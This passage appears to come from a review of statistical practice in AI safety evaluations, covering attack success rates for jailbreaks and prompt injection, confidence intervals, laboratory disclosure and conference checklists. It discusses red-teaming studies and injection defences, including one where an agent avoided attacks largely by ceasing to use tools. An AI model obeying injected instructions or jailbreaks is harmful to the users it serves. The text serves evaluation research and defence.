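With 250 independent trials per model and a baseline of 30%, that correction raises the minimum detectable effect from about 11 percentage points to about 14.5. A study of this size can therefore distinguish very different models but not rank similar ones.

Abstracts often report a count of wins instead of effect sizes. The defence in *PACE* had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other systems and tied for lowest in 14. One successful attack can decide a comparison, so the count does not show how much better the defence is. The abstract also reports no successes in 30 attempts by an attacker that adapted to the defence. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the true success rate is 9.5%.

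Confidence intervals can be easy to add to finished work. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), which trains models to resist prompt injection, gives Clopper-Pearson intervals for its main results in an appendix. The researchers multiplied each printed percentage by the number of test cases and rounded to get the number of successes. A reader can do the same for any paper that states its number of cases. A percentage printed to one decimal place identifies the exact count if there are fewer than 1,000 cases.

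Liang and colleagues were more careful in their study of security tests, in which no comparison was significant. They fixed each family of comparisons and applied Holm's correction within it. Their program also stops the analysis if a planned run is missing, the wrong model answered or a file has changed. These checks prevent failed runs from dropping out of one arm unnoticed, a problem that confidence intervals would not reveal.

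### What laboratories disclose

Laboratories describe their safety tests in model cards, also called system cards. In a preliminary review of nine public laboratory documents, Kaur found only one pass-or-fail result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine documents reported how strongly responses to the same prompt were correlated.

The nine include the card for Claude 2, and its figure of four prompts out of 328 is probably that one result. Claude 2 dates from 2023, so the review partly describes older practice. Anthropic's more recent browser test of Claude Opus 5 also gives both numbers, with no successes in 129 scenarios.

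Large internal test sets give laboratories an advantage that outside researchers can't easily check. Beyer and colleagues name OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), on training models to reason about safety rules, as one of the few papers that report uncertainty. They calculate that some of its key results would be inconclusive at the 5% level if based only on the public test sets.

Kaur proposes a form with 22 entries for reporting a test with no successful attack. A laboratory would complete it for each model and each type of harm. The entries that matter most for the methods described here are:

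- what counts as one trial, such as a prompt or a whole red-teaming campaign
- the number of trials and the number of harmful outcomes, both as exact counts
- the number of responses per prompt and their intra-cluster correlation
- an exact upper bound, with a second bound that allows for the correlation
- the minimum detectable effect, chosen before the test, and the power to detect it

The last of these, which the form labels "observed power", is ordinary planned power because the effect size does not come from the results.

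Kaur says a laboratory already has all the data it needs to complete the form. That is true of the counts but doubtful for some other entries. One is how often the test would wrongly flag an acceptable model, which Kaur elsewhere calls hard to estimate. Another is how closely the prompts resemble each kind of real use, including attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks.

The form also has no entry for multiple comparisons. If a laboratory fills it in for 20 types of harm and the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 of its 95% upper bounds hold could be as low as 36%.

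### What checklists and official guidance ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to state in a checklist whether their paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. Under the checklist's instructions, authors should state what kind of variation the error bars cover, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. Wald intervals have this problem near zero.

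Authors may answer "no" if they justify it, for example because repeating the experiment would cost too much. The checklist has no question about statistical power or corrections for multiple comparisons. The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics ask a similar question, which includes whether a reported number is a maximum, a mean or the result of a single run. The review by Bean and colleagues covered both groups of conferences, so these questions have not made intervals routine.

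Checklists for machine learning research also grew out of problems with training models. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that the standard reproducibility checklist covers the random seeds, hardware and settings used in training. It only partly covers agent tests, whose results also depend on the tools, the stopping rule and the software environment.

Official guidance is newer, and much of it concerns benchmarks with fixed questions. NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests of language models, in early 2026. Such a guide suits a fixed set of attack cases but fits less well when a human attacker changes strategy after each failure. NIST's AI 800-3 is the work by Keller and colleagues on benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The best-practice document that Singapore's AI safety institute published in July 2026 excludes red-team testing from its scope.

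Beyer and colleagues want every new test set to include a small, fixed subset for development, and a paper's main claims to rest on the full set. This would stop researchers from choosing their own 50 prompts. Beyer and colleagues also call for larger test sets and cite AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, as a step in that direction.

Yu and colleagues recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, because the test prompts are not a random sample of what users ask. They also propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. The table shows their formula applied to their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model.

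| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Published result | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.007% | 0.007% |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1.15% | 0.15% |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.12% | 0.90% |

Two of the published results don't match the formula. In the published figures, unrefused requests about violence are almost ten times as common as those about sexual content, but under the formula they are about a sixth as common. Readers can find the mistake only because the paper includes the inputs. The method is useful for estimating how often ordinary users encounter harmful output, but it is of little use for assessing deliberate attacks, because attackers choose the type of request that works and can repeat it.

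### When better statistics would not change the conclusion

A confidence interval does not correct for a test that measures the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a large jailbreak study which concluded that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worked best for political activities, with a success rate above 80%, although OpenAI's policy prohibited such uses. Answering a harmless question about politics is not a jailbreak, and they call the study's conclusion misleading because the test prompts did not properly represent requests that would break the policy.

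Limited compute is a better reason for small samples than for missing confidence intervals, because calculating an interval for prompts already tested takes almost no extra compute. With its default settings, GCG needs 256,000 passes through the model for a single prompt, so a university group may not be able to test hundreds of prompts. Beyer and colleagues accept that noisy results can still show that an idea works, but they add that small, inconsistent subsets force later researchers to rerun older methods to make a fair comparison.

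Large effects can be checked with simpler statistics. Bounite and Iklassov tested a defence that adds a warning around the user's task. On the model Mistral Nemo, it lowered the attack success rate by 26.2 points under one hash seed and 25.1 under another. To check whether the seed could explain this, they took the share of verdicts that changed between seeds in each arm and added the two shares, which gave 6.2 points. Even if every changed verdict had moved against the defence, the seed could not have produced a drop of 25 points. This comparison needs only two runs per arm and does not assume independence.

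Only five of 18 combinations of defence and agent passed this strict test. It covers only changes to the hash seed that affect no more verdicts than the measured change did. Researchers still need an interval to account for the choice of attack cases.

A large, well-established drop in attack success can also occur partly because the agent stops acting. With the warning, the Mistral agent used tools in 40.8% of cases, compared with 94.6% without it. Of the 110 attacks that the defence stopped, 76 ended without a tool call, so the agent had often avoided the attack by doing nothing. Among the cases in which it still acted, the attack success rate fell from 32.8% to 11.9%, which suggests that inaction was not the only reason for the drop.

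Statistics matter most when effects are small. Another defence repeats the user's task after every tool result. On Llama 3.1 8B, single runs showed a drop in the success rate of 4.5 points under one seed and 1.8 under another, and the strict test could not distinguish either drop from the effect of the seed. Bounite and Iklassov then ran the model with and without the defence under the same eight random tool orders, with the analysis fixed in advance. The success rate was lower with the defence in all eight, by an average of 4.8 points (p = 0.016 after correction for two comparisons). Most of the 39 effects in the Agent Security Bench paper are no larger than this one, so it cannot be argued that they are large enough to need no statistical test.
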